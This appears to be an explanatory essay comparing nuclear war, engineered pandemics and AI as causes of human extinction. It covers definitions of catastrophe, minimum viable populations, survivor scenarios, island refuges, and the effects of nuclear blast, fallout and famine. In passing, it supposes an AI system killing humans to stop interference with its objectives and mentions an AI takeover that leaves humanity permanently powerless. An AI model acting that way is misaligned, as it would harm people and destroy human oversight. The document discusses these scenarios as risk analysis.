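# Human extinction by nuclear war, engineered disease or AI, and the fate of other species

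## What separates a global catastrophe, human extinction and the end of all species

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the rest cannot sustain the species. Writers on the subject most often name three man-made threats: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

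The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the sentence is so short that it is unclear whether AI, pandemics and nuclear war threaten the same thing. On a close reading, "extinction" applies only to AI, while pandemics and nuclear war are "societal-scale risks". The press release's headline went further and placed the extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which could suggest that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

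In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the proposed causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly and that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be its primary cause. He is less sure about engineered organisms. Among the AI scenarios, he considers loss of control over systems that outthink people the most directly linked to extinction.

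### Six outcomes

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does grave harm worldwide, and researchers disagree about how much harm it takes. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two thresholds. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, which would leave 90% alive. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

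The death of *most* people is a much worse event. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which would leave about three billion alive. Other modellers expect less soot and a milder outcome.

Civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of industry, trade and government while people are still alive. It can happen without most people dying first. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's account, Gopal and colleagues describe a "wildfire" pandemic that disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement; once those fail, hunger and violence can kill people who were never infected.

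Human extinction requires that nobody is left, or nobody who can carry on the species. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg give the example of enough deadly toxin in the atmosphere to poison people everywhere. They also describe how extinction could happen slowly, without anyone dying early, if an environmental change pushed the average number of viable offspring below replacement. Each generation would then be smaller than the last until nobody was left.

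A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of all species, by convention more than 75%. The latest of the five in the past 500 million years came 66 million years ago, and the leading explanation is the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two opposing views on whether the same impact would wipe out humanity today. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the extinction risk would be high, while Salotti expects some human populations to survive. People might therefore survive a mass extinction. Human extinction without a mass extinction is easier to imagine, since a virus that infects only humans could wipe them out and leave nearly all other species alive.

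The last outcome is the sterilisation of Earth, the end of all life, including microbes. The ageing Sun, for example, is growing brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, by ÓhÉigeartaigh's figures. The hardiest microbes will survive for some time after that.

### Why "existential" covers more than extinction

Much of the literature uses another term, existential catastrophe, which overlaps with these six. It means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, so it includes cases where people survive, sometimes in their billions. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three such cases. In the first, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses technology to take permanent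 control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the planet can support, without making extinction come any sooner.

Greaves also argues that "extinction" covers some events that need not be catastrophes. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only a *premature* end can matter for decisions. And if descendants of another species, or machines, took humanity's place and were both intelligent and sentient, she holds that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Her best definition in terms of extinction therefore refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. Readers who care about human beings in particular will find that a large concession. This change matters most for AI, the only one of the three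 threats that might leave a successor.

People can agree on the facts about nuclear winter and still label it differently. Nuclear winter is years of cold and dim light after soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere. Baum (2015), in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, quotes the climate scientist Alan Robock, who thinks extinction is unlikely because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Baum does not rule out extinction, but he worries more that small groups of survivors would be extremely vulnerable to the next disaster and might never rebuild civilisation to its present level. The war could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if Robock's forecast is right.

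This makes risk estimates hard to compare. ÓhÉigeartaigh limits his review to extinction but treats "existential risk" as interchangeable with it. On engineered disease, he contrasts Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who call the likelihood of full human extinction extremely low, with Ord, who gives 1 in 30 for the coming century. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a pandemic whose survivors never rebuild, so the two sides probably disagree less than their figures suggest. The problem is worse for AI, because a takeover that left every human alive but permanently powerless would count as existential. Comparing an "existential" figure for AI with an "extinction" figure for nuclear war will therefore make AI look more dangerous than it would if both figures covered the same outcomes.

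### How few survivors count as extinction

Even "extinction" has no fixed meaning. The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody had to forecast literal extinction.

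A world with 4,999 people would therefore have counted as one without humans, even if their descendants later repopulated it. The threshold is practical, since a few thousand people scattered over several continents may have no future, and it is easier to judge how many people would survive than whether they would recover. But every case with no survivors is also a case with fewer than 5,000, so the tournament's extinction figures can only be too high as estimates of the chance that everyone dies. This includes the median expert's 6% by 2100, which the institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* alongside 20% for a catastrophe.

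In a separate question, participants in the same tournament predicted the year of human extinction. Williams, who wrote up the answers with the institute, reports that the organisers counted a biological creature as human if it met any one of three conditions: it was descended from the people of 2022 through a chain of live births, it could have viable offspring with them, or at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would recognise it as *Homo*. Under the first condition, remote descendants would still be human even if they had become a new species. Sentient machines would not be, a point on which the organisers differed from Greaves.

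### Parfit's three outcomes

Discussions of why it matters whether a disaster kills everyone or nearly everyone usually start with a page from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. He writes that most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

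Parfit's reason is the length of the future. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity survives, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history, and only a war that kills everyone would destroy the rest. Parfit thought that people with very different values could accept this. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would count the lost future happiness. People who think the mere sum unimportant and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would count the lost future achievements, since the highest ones probably lie ahead.

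The argument needs a factual premise that Parfit does not defend in the passage: that the surviving 1% would recover. Suppose that *P* is the value of the lives of everyone now alive, *F* the value of all later history, and *r* the chance that the survivors rebuild, and count a failure to rebuild as the loss of all of *F*. Then

- the step from peace to the 99% war costs 0.99*P* + (1 − *r*)*F*;
- the step from the 99% war to the 100% war costs 0.01*P* + *rF*.

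If *F* is vastly larger than *P*, the second step is greater only when *r* is above about one half, and "very much greater" only when recovery is close to certain. Someone who doubts that survivors would rebuild could share all of Parfit's values and still say that most of the loss comes with the 99% war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open and important question how likely a collapse is to be permanent.

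Other critics reject the values behind Parfit's argument. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't count as somebody, so only the victims matter. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion and the step to 100% adds 80 million, so the ordinary opinion that Parfit set out to correct would be right. Greaves says only that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about how bad extinction is, and she treats the matter as controversial.

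Parfit had described a problem for this objection in the same chapter. Large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy and escaped radiation kills people centuries later. Those people would never have existed under the safer policy, so the choice was worse for none of them (assuming their lives were worth living). Most of us still think the choice was wrong, which is hard to explain if only harm to particular people counts. Parfit admitted that he had not found the principle that would explain it either. His case for the second gap is therefore strong for anyone who already gives weight to future lives, but it does not prove the point to anyone who doesn't.

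Greaves notes that some writers think an early end to humanity would be a net gain, even on utilitarian grounds, because of what people do to animals.

### Three questions for every case

Whether or not one shares Parfit's values, one needs to know whether a given disaster would leave anyone alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from any one risk as a product of three terms, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. Most public argument about nuclear war concerns *c*, but the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction lies in *e*, which depends on how the harm reaches the people who are hardest to reach. To analyze this, they sort risks into five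 types, which can be reduced to three questions: how far does the harm reach, does it stop by itself, and does anyone or anything pursue the survivors?

Threats differ greatly in how much of the world they can reach. A gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from deep space, could strike the entire planet. A virus spreads only where people carry it, and to cause extinction directly it would have to reach disaster shelters, submarines and the villages of isolated peoples. A long incubation period helps it reach them, because travellers spread the infection before anyone knows they should stay at home.

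Some harms also fade with time. Soot and dust settle out of the air, so the danger to the species from a nuclear or asteroid winter depends on whether the cold outlasts the survivors' food. The threat from an organism that could live and multiply in soil and water without human hosts would have no fixed end. The danger from a collapse has no fixed end either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that losing some vital ability might take hundreds or thousands of years to cause extinction, perhaps through a later disaster that an advanced society would have avoided easily.

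Pursuit is the rarest feature, and it changes the problem most. Soot and viruses have no aims, but an adversary who wants nobody to survive, whether a group of humans or a machine, can work out where people will hide and act first. In their worked examples, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class an engineered pandemic as a risk that people carry with them and a nuclear winter as one that ruins the habitat. An AI system that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives is classed as a risk with an agent behind it. The three threats in the 2023 statement thus fall into three different classes, though real cases could mix them. For example, terrorists who kept releasing new pathogens wherever survivors turned up would add pursuit to a pandemic.

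## How few survivors could keep humanity going

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations figure of 8.3 billion for the same month. Death tolls given as percentages hide how many people would be left. A 99% toll leaves a hundred times as many survivors as a 99.99% toll, though the two percentages look similar.

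| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

If 99% of people died, about as many would remain as now live in Germany. A disaster would have to kill all but six people in every ten million to leave fewer than 5,000, the level below which the 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct.

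### What a minimum viable population depends on

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist over many generations. Conservation biologists' estimates of this number come from other species. Traill and Brook (2007) pooled 141 sources on 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* models 102 species and reports a median of 5,816 adults. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* covers 1,198 species and reports a median of only 1,377.

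The last two medians are based on different chances and lengths of survival. The median population needed for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations was 5,816 adults. For a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, it was 1,377. If a human generation takes 25 years, 40 generations is 1,000 years, while 100 years is only four generations. In each case, half the species needed more than the median.

Such estimates account for several dangers. In a small group most possible partners are relatives, so children more often inherit two copies of a harmful recessive gene, and more of them are sickly or infertile. A small group can also die out by chance. If its next generation consists of five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex; with fifty children the chance is negligible. Bad years and catastrophes can kill a small population before its genes become a problem. The estimates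 also assume that survivors can find each other. If 5,000 people live in 500 bands of ten that never meet, each band must breed as a population of ten.

An older rule of thumb is that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long run. Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, thinks both numbers are too low. Traill, Brook and colleagues, in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, reviewed decades of estimates and concluded that populations need thousands of individuals. Other biologists doubt that one number can apply to all species, and part of the dispute is over whether species with fewer than 5,000 individuals should get less conservation funding.

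The animal figures may be too high for humans, because we can store food, plan marriages and move away from a drought, though we also breed slowly. A few thousand survivors seems a reasonable working minimum. A population of 830,000 would be more than a hundred times the vertebrate median.

### What survivors would live on

Even a group of survivors large enough to sustain a population would need food. In a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez tried to work out what would happen to the survivors of three increasingly severe catastrophes. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. If so, the question has had little study, since she reports spending no more than ten hours on any one part of the analysis and calls it a first step.

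She assumes each catastrophe has happened and asks whether it would lead to extinction within about a generation. She uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government stop working at the same time for more than six months. She gives her odds in words, and Grilo (2022) records the numbers behind them in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*.

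Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died, say in a pandemic, and buildings and climate were unharmed. Some of the experts she consulted think it could, because modern systems are so tightly connected. She cites an experiment in which people ran an imaginary power company that served ten cities. Those who could shift spare power between cities were 35 times more likely to lose all ten at once. One reader of her post argued that half the people would need half the food and could keep the best half of the farmland running. Another replied that workers would stay at home for fear of infection.

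If collapse came, she thinks food in shops and stores would feed billions of people for several months to a year. She expects violent competition to reduce the population to between 10 million and 100 million, for whom the supplies might last a decade or more. This "grace period" would give people time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to survive with the skills and inputs to keep farming. She puts the chance of extinction below 1 in 10,000.

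In Rodriguez's scenario, **ninety percent of people die** in a nuclear war that wrecks infrastructure and brings on nuclear winter, leaving 800 million alive (she rounds the world's population to 8 billion). The section on nuclear war covers how far soot would cut harvests. In the models she uses, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by only 5 to 10, so farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and central Africa. Elsewhere, people would live on leftover stocks, fish and whatever they could grow in the cold, for ten years at most. She assumes the war destroys 55% of the stocks.

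She also considers radiation. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, which would proportionally reduce that area to 7.5%. Abandoned reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive, and puts the chance of extinction at 1% to 10%. One commenter thought even 1% was too high, because a population of 800 million would roughly match the world's in 1750, and farmers know far more now.

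**If all but one in ten thousand people died** in a war with both nuclear and biological weapons, about 800,000 would survive. Food would be easier in one respect, because even the scarcest supplies would in theory last them 50 years, so only spoilage would limit how long they could rely on them. Rodriguez worries more about how thinly people would be spread. She expects droughts, storms and epidemics to cut their number to tens of thousands over the following decades, and some groups might be too small to last, or too frightened of infection to meet others. She puts the chance of extinction in this case at 10% to 30%. She thinks the chance would rise above 50% at some point as the number of initial survivors fell from 80,000 to 8,000, even with infrastructure and climate intact.

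Her optimism rests largely on a calculation. If survivors live in *N* separate groups, and each group independently has a probability *q* of dying out, then the probability that they all die out is *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it is 45%. With eight groups of 100,000 it is 92%, though she finds it hard to believe that such a large group would have a 99% chance of dying out. At 80%, the highest she would accept for a group of that size, the chance that all eight die out is 17%.

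### Scattered groups and lost skills

The formula works only if the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez admits that they would not be entirely. A nuclear winter would chill all of them, and all would have lived through the same horror. Suppose something kills every group with probability *c*, such as a winter much longer than the models predict. The chance of extinction is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*N*</sup>, which cannot fall below *c* however many groups there are. Her estimate of 10% to 30% for the worst case is far above what the formula for independent groups gives for hundreds of small groups, even very fragile ones, so much of that risk must come from dangers that the groups share.

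One group's survival also wouldn't guarantee humanity's. If 99% of groups fail, 800,000 people become 8,000 on average, whatever the size of the groups, and 8,000 is the bottom of the range in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. These 8,000 would have better prospects than 8,000 people picked at random, because they would already have learned to feed themselves, but they might be scattered across 80 villages on different continents.

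Rodriguez would be less troubled by this than a conservation biologist, because she puts the minimum viable population at only 100 to 1,000 people. A commenter pointed out that she uses the term more narrowly than usual, for genetic diversity alone, and deals with natural disasters separately. Another commenter traced the figure of 100 to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who took it as a reference point because groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. Rodriguez adds that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and that their numbers grew despite high rates of several inherited diseases.

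These examples show that a small group can survive inbreeding. They are weaker evidence about the other dangers it would face. The Ashkenazi founders lived among much larger populations with working farms and markets. We know about the seventy people who reached a new continent because they succeeded, while groups of that size that died out left no descendants to study.

To consider whether small groups could find each other, Rodriguez imagines the 800,000 survivors in 80,000 bands of ten, spread evenly over the land. Each band would have roughly 1,900 square kilometres, a square about 43 kilometres on a side, which she compares to Oxfordshire. For groups of 100, the side would be about 140 kilometres. People would also converge on rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Cars would run for a few years, and people could signal with hilltop fires without any technology. Her calculation leaves out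 mountains and oceans and assumes that people are looking for each other, which many would have good reason not to do after a biological attack. She accepts that they might avoid strangers for months or years, but doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

I think she is probably right about that, but the argument needs isolation and contact at once.

 

Groups of survivors that never meet cannot infect each other, but each may be too small to last. Trade and marriage between groups can spread disease or lead to war. The groups would therefore need to stay apart until the pathogen has died out, then meet before their numbers fall too low.

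A more familiar worry is that survivors would lack the skills to stay alive. Rodriguez takes her examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes well-equipped European explorers dying in places where local people lived comfortably. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. In Australia, the Burke and Wills expedition did not know how to prepare nardoo, a plant that slowly strips the body of vitamin B1 if prepared incorrectly. But when Rodriguez looked in a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved such explorers, she found nearly all of it. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, rope and plastic bottles.

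Survivors who had only read about farming would lack practice, and they would face difficulties that no handbook solves. Commenters noted that modern crop varieties may do badly without fertiliser and pesticides, and that the crops best suited to a cooled tropics mostly grow far from the tropics, so someone would have to move the seed. One feared that people would scavenge and fight over leftovers without learning anything useful. Rodriguez had listed David Denkenberger, who directs the food-resilience group ALLFED, among the experts who do not expect the number of survivors to fall below the minimum. He appears to have replied under the post, agreeing but calling the probability of extinction "non-negligible".

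### A second disaster

Rodriguez explicitly leaves out a second catastrophe, whether soon after the first or centuries later. Her low odds therefore do not cover the case that worries Baum, in which another catastrophe wipes out an already weakened population. Four disasters in a row that each killed 99% of people would reduce humanity from 8.3 billion to 83.

Later disasters would not necessarily kill the same share of people. A virus spreads poorly among people who rarely travel, and a drought or hurricane strikes one region. In 1931, the worst year of the past century for natural disasters, they killed about 3.5 million people, just under 0.2% of humanity. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba supervolcano nearly wiped out our ancestors 74,000 years ago, as researchers once thought. Rodriguez acknowledges that the danger is much greater if all the survivors live in one place.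 If only part of Australia were habitable, a single shock might reach everyone.

How long the population stays small matters as much as how small it is. A group of 1,000 that grows by 1% a year needs about 460 years to reach 100,000, while one that grows by 0.1% needs about 4,600. If, for illustration, every year brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shock that would wipe out any population below 100,000, the fast-growing group would have a 37% chance of being wiped out before it reached that size, and the slow-growing group a 99% chance.

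War is the hardest threat to survivors to dismiss. Rodriguez thinks people who can barely feed themselves are unlikely to manage a nuclear or biological attack, and that fighting would mostly stop once there was enough food for everyone. A commenter objected that this inability would protect survivors only until some group got its systems working again, which might happen before anyone restored law, treaties or a chain of command. If so, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because the weapons would still be usable. People also fight for revenge, which billions of deaths would give them reason to seek, and some arm themselves because they fear their neighbours are about to attack. These motives don't make extinction likely, since scattered villages are poor targets for anyone who isn't deliberately hunting survivors, but they suggest that her estimates understate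 the total risk.

### Islands as refuges

One approach is to choose in advance the places most likely to survive. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people each, so even the smallest population is about forty times the vertebrate median. They compared the islands in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The rest, including rich islands such as Japan and Malta, were well behind. They did not settle how fast each government could close its borders, or whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would make a better refuge than a whole country.

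Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scores islands as refuges from 0 to 1 using 14 measures. According to Newswise, these include education, military capability, health security and vulnerability to climate change. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58, followed by Japan and Cuba. The pair also looked at visitor numbers, distance from the nearest landmass and how the islands fared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 comparison is useful, although a virus that killed a far larger share of those infected would put more strain on ports, hospitals and border guards.

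The criteria for a refuge are different for nuclear winter, because closing the borders does not keep out the cold. An island's prospects depend on how much its climate cools and whether it can feed itself and maintain essential services without trade. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, therefore look to island nations in the Southern Hemisphere. Iceland's remoteness is an advantage against a virus, but it lies in the hemisphere that would cool more, so its case as a refuge would have to rest on food, above all fish. New Zealand does well on both criteria, and Wilson told the University of Otago that it is relatively well placed to survive a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere.

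A commenter on the collapse analysis warned that migrants with working ships might overwhelm refuges in Oceania during a nuclear winter. Australia and New Zealand are also close together, so a regional disaster is more likely to affect both than it would be to affect two refuges on opposite sides of the world.

### Surviving and rebuilding

Boyd and Wilson look for refuges from which a large technological society could start again. This is a much harder test than the one in the collapse analysis, where a few thousand subsistence farmers would count as success. Global & Disaster Medicine reports their advice that New Zealand invest in resilience and rehearse rapid border controls.

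In his paper, Hanson supposes that a hundred people in close contact might live by hunting and gathering, slowly return to farming, and regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years. Humanity would have escaped extinction, but it would have gone without industry for longer than it has so far been farming.

Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, because they would inherit books, improved crops and huge amounts of already mined metal. But industry depends on a division of labour that a small population cannot maintain. Rodriguez gives the example of a microchip maker whose components each come from a different factory, so that losing one factory stops production. A village can repair a plough, but even a country of several million people with surplus food may depend on imports for tractors, medicines and spare parts for its power stations.

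## Full-scale nuclear war

A full-scale nuclear war today would be between the United States and Russia, which own about 86% of the world's warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) lists roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. Russia has 5,420, the United States has 5,042, and China is next with 620. About 2,400 of the total are waiting for dismantlement, which leaves 9,745 for military use.

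The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,300 in 1986, but the decline may be ending. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count 4,012 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, about 100 more than a year earlier. They expect that countries may soon add new warheads faster than Russia and the United States dismantle old ones. New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

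A war with these weapons could kill through blast and fire, radioactive fallout, and nuclear winter. Most of the argument about extinction concerns nuclear winter. The deaths from blast and fallout are still worth calculating, because many people believe the existing weapons could destroy the world several times over.

### Blast and fire

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, estimates the area that all the world's warheads could flatten. He assumes 14,000 warheads of one megaton each (the explosive power of a million tons of TNT). This deliberately overstates their power, since he thinks the true average is nearer 100 kilotons, a tenth as much. A one-megaton burst knocks down most houses over 155 square kilometres. Ladish counts everyone in that area as dead, though many would survive.

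He compares his total of 2.17 million square kilometres with a land surface of 510.1 million, but that figure includes the oceans. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres. The table repeats his calculation with the correct land area and the current number of warheads. It also adds a column for 100-kiloton weapons, using the rule that the area of blast damage grows with the two-thirds power of the yield.

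| | Ladish's figures | Corrected, 1 megaton each | Corrected, 100 kilotons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 14,000 | 12,187 | 12,187 |
| Area flattened by each (km²) | 155 | 155 | 33 |
| Total area flattened (million km²) | 2.17 | 1.89 | 0.41 |
| Share of all land | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of urban land, at 2% of all land | 21% | 63% | 14% |

The correction hardly matters for people in the countryside, since almost 99% of the land lies outside the blasts even in the worst column, but it weakens Ladish's comparison with cities. With one-megaton weapons, the blasts could cover nearly two-thirds of the world's urban land, compared with his estimate of about a fifth. With more realistic yields, the share falls to about a seventh, and even that assumes that nine governments divide the world's cities among themselves and never hit the same place twice. As Ladish points out, a war between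 NATO, Russia and China would give nobody a reason to bomb most of Africa or South America.

The number of direct deaths depends on what the two sides target. Xia and colleagues use a scenario in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons strike cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They expect this to kill 360 million people directly, a little over 4% of humanity. In her series on nuclear war, Rodriguez expects 30 million to 75 million direct deaths, because she thinks both sides would aim mainly at each other's weapons.

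### Fallout

A warhead that explodes at ground level sucks up soil and rubble, which mix with radioactive material from the bomb and fall back downwind, mostly within a day. A burst high in the air produces little local fallout. Military planners generally prefer air bursts against cities and industry, since air bursts spread the blast further, and keep ground bursts for hardened targets such as missile silos. The worst fallout would therefore land near and downwind of military sites.

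A dose of about 400 rads kills roughly half of those who receive it. Ladish estimates that a one-megaton ground burst would create a dose rate above 100 rads an hour, enough to kill most people who stay outdoors, across 8,000 square kilometres. He finds that 14,000 warheads could cover 112 million square kilometres. His error about the land area matters much more here, because it made this seem to be only about 22% of the land. Today's 12,187 warheads could cover 97 million square kilometres, or 65% of the actual land area.

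That result requires every warhead to yield one megaton and explode on the ground, with the plumes spread across all the continents without overlapping. If the contaminated area shrinks roughly in proportion to the yield, 100-kiloton warheads would contaminate 6% or 7% of the land. Wind would also leave unpredictable gaps.

Fallout also weakens quickly. A standard rule of thumb is that the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Ground that gives 100 rads an hour after one hour gives 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. People could survive by staying behind enough earth or concrete for a few weeks, and Ladish thinks many could dig an adequate shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards. People in most of the Southern Hemisphere would not need a shelter, since particles that travel that far through the upper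 atmosphere usually come down after the lethal period.

A strike on a nuclear power station or a store of spent fuel would spread material that stays radioactive much longer. Ladish expects this material to travel several hundred kilometres at most, so it could ruin whole regions but would not reach other continents.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

Soot from a nuclear war would cause cold that can affect even people unharmed by blast or fallout. Researchers measure this soot in teragrams (one teragram is a million tonnes).

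The amount that burns depends first on the choice of targets, because cities contain far more fuel than the farmland around a missile silo. Rodriguez uses 18 grams of fuel per square centimetre for American cities and 12 for Russian ones, compared with 0.03 to 0.55 for open country near military targets. The flash from a warhead ignites material kilometres away. The blast wave then puts out some of these fires but starts others in the wreckage.

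If there is enough fuel and the wind is light, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. Otherwise, the wind drives the fire across the city in a line, and the smoke does not rise as high. The height of the smoke matters because rain and snow remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can last for years.

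Sunlight, as well as the fire's heat, can lift soot into the stratosphere. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, a 2007 study by Alan Robock and others, gives this mechanism as one reason why even 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could change the climate for years. Recent wildfires support this part of the theory. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 and Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 rose in the sunlight, circled the world and stayed aloft for months, although it contained at most 0.02 teragrams of soot.

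Once the soot has spread, less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops need a minimum number of warm days to ripen, and a summer several degrees colder may not provide them.

The amount of soot that matters can be written as a product:

*M* = *A* × *F* × *b* × *s* × *h*

Here *A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel on each unit of that area, *b* the share of the fuel that burns, *s* the share of burned fuel that turns into soot, and *h* the share of soot that gets high enough to last. None of these is well known for a modern city. If each were too high by a factor of two, the product would be too high by a factor of 32. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 teragrams of soot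 for a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Most later studies of a US–Russia war have simply used 150.

### The famine in the models

Xia and colleagues worked out how much food people would have left with each of six amounts of soot. They ran a climate model for each amount, then used its temperatures, rainfall and sunlight in a crop model that covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed that other crops would suffer the same average loss as these four. They used the climate model's sea temperatures and plankton growth in a separate model of ocean fishing.

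The version below also assumes that all international trade in food stops, because exporting countries keep what they have, and that stored food runs out in the first year. People eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country then feeds as many of its people as it can on 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing.

| Soot (teragrams) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
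|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes the US–Russia war. The study uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so in the worst case 80% of humanity starves and about 1.4 billion people have enough to eat. If people also ate all the food households now throw away, the toll would fall only to 5.08 billion.

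In the 150-teragram case, the air over the world's cropland cools by as much as 14.8 degrees Celsius. (The world as a whole was about 5 degrees colder than today in the last ice age.) Production of the four crops falls by around 90% three to four years after the war. Fishing declines less because the ocean holds its heat and plankton growth falls by only 37%. But it cannot make up for the lost crops, since the world's crops weigh 24 times as much as its wild catch.

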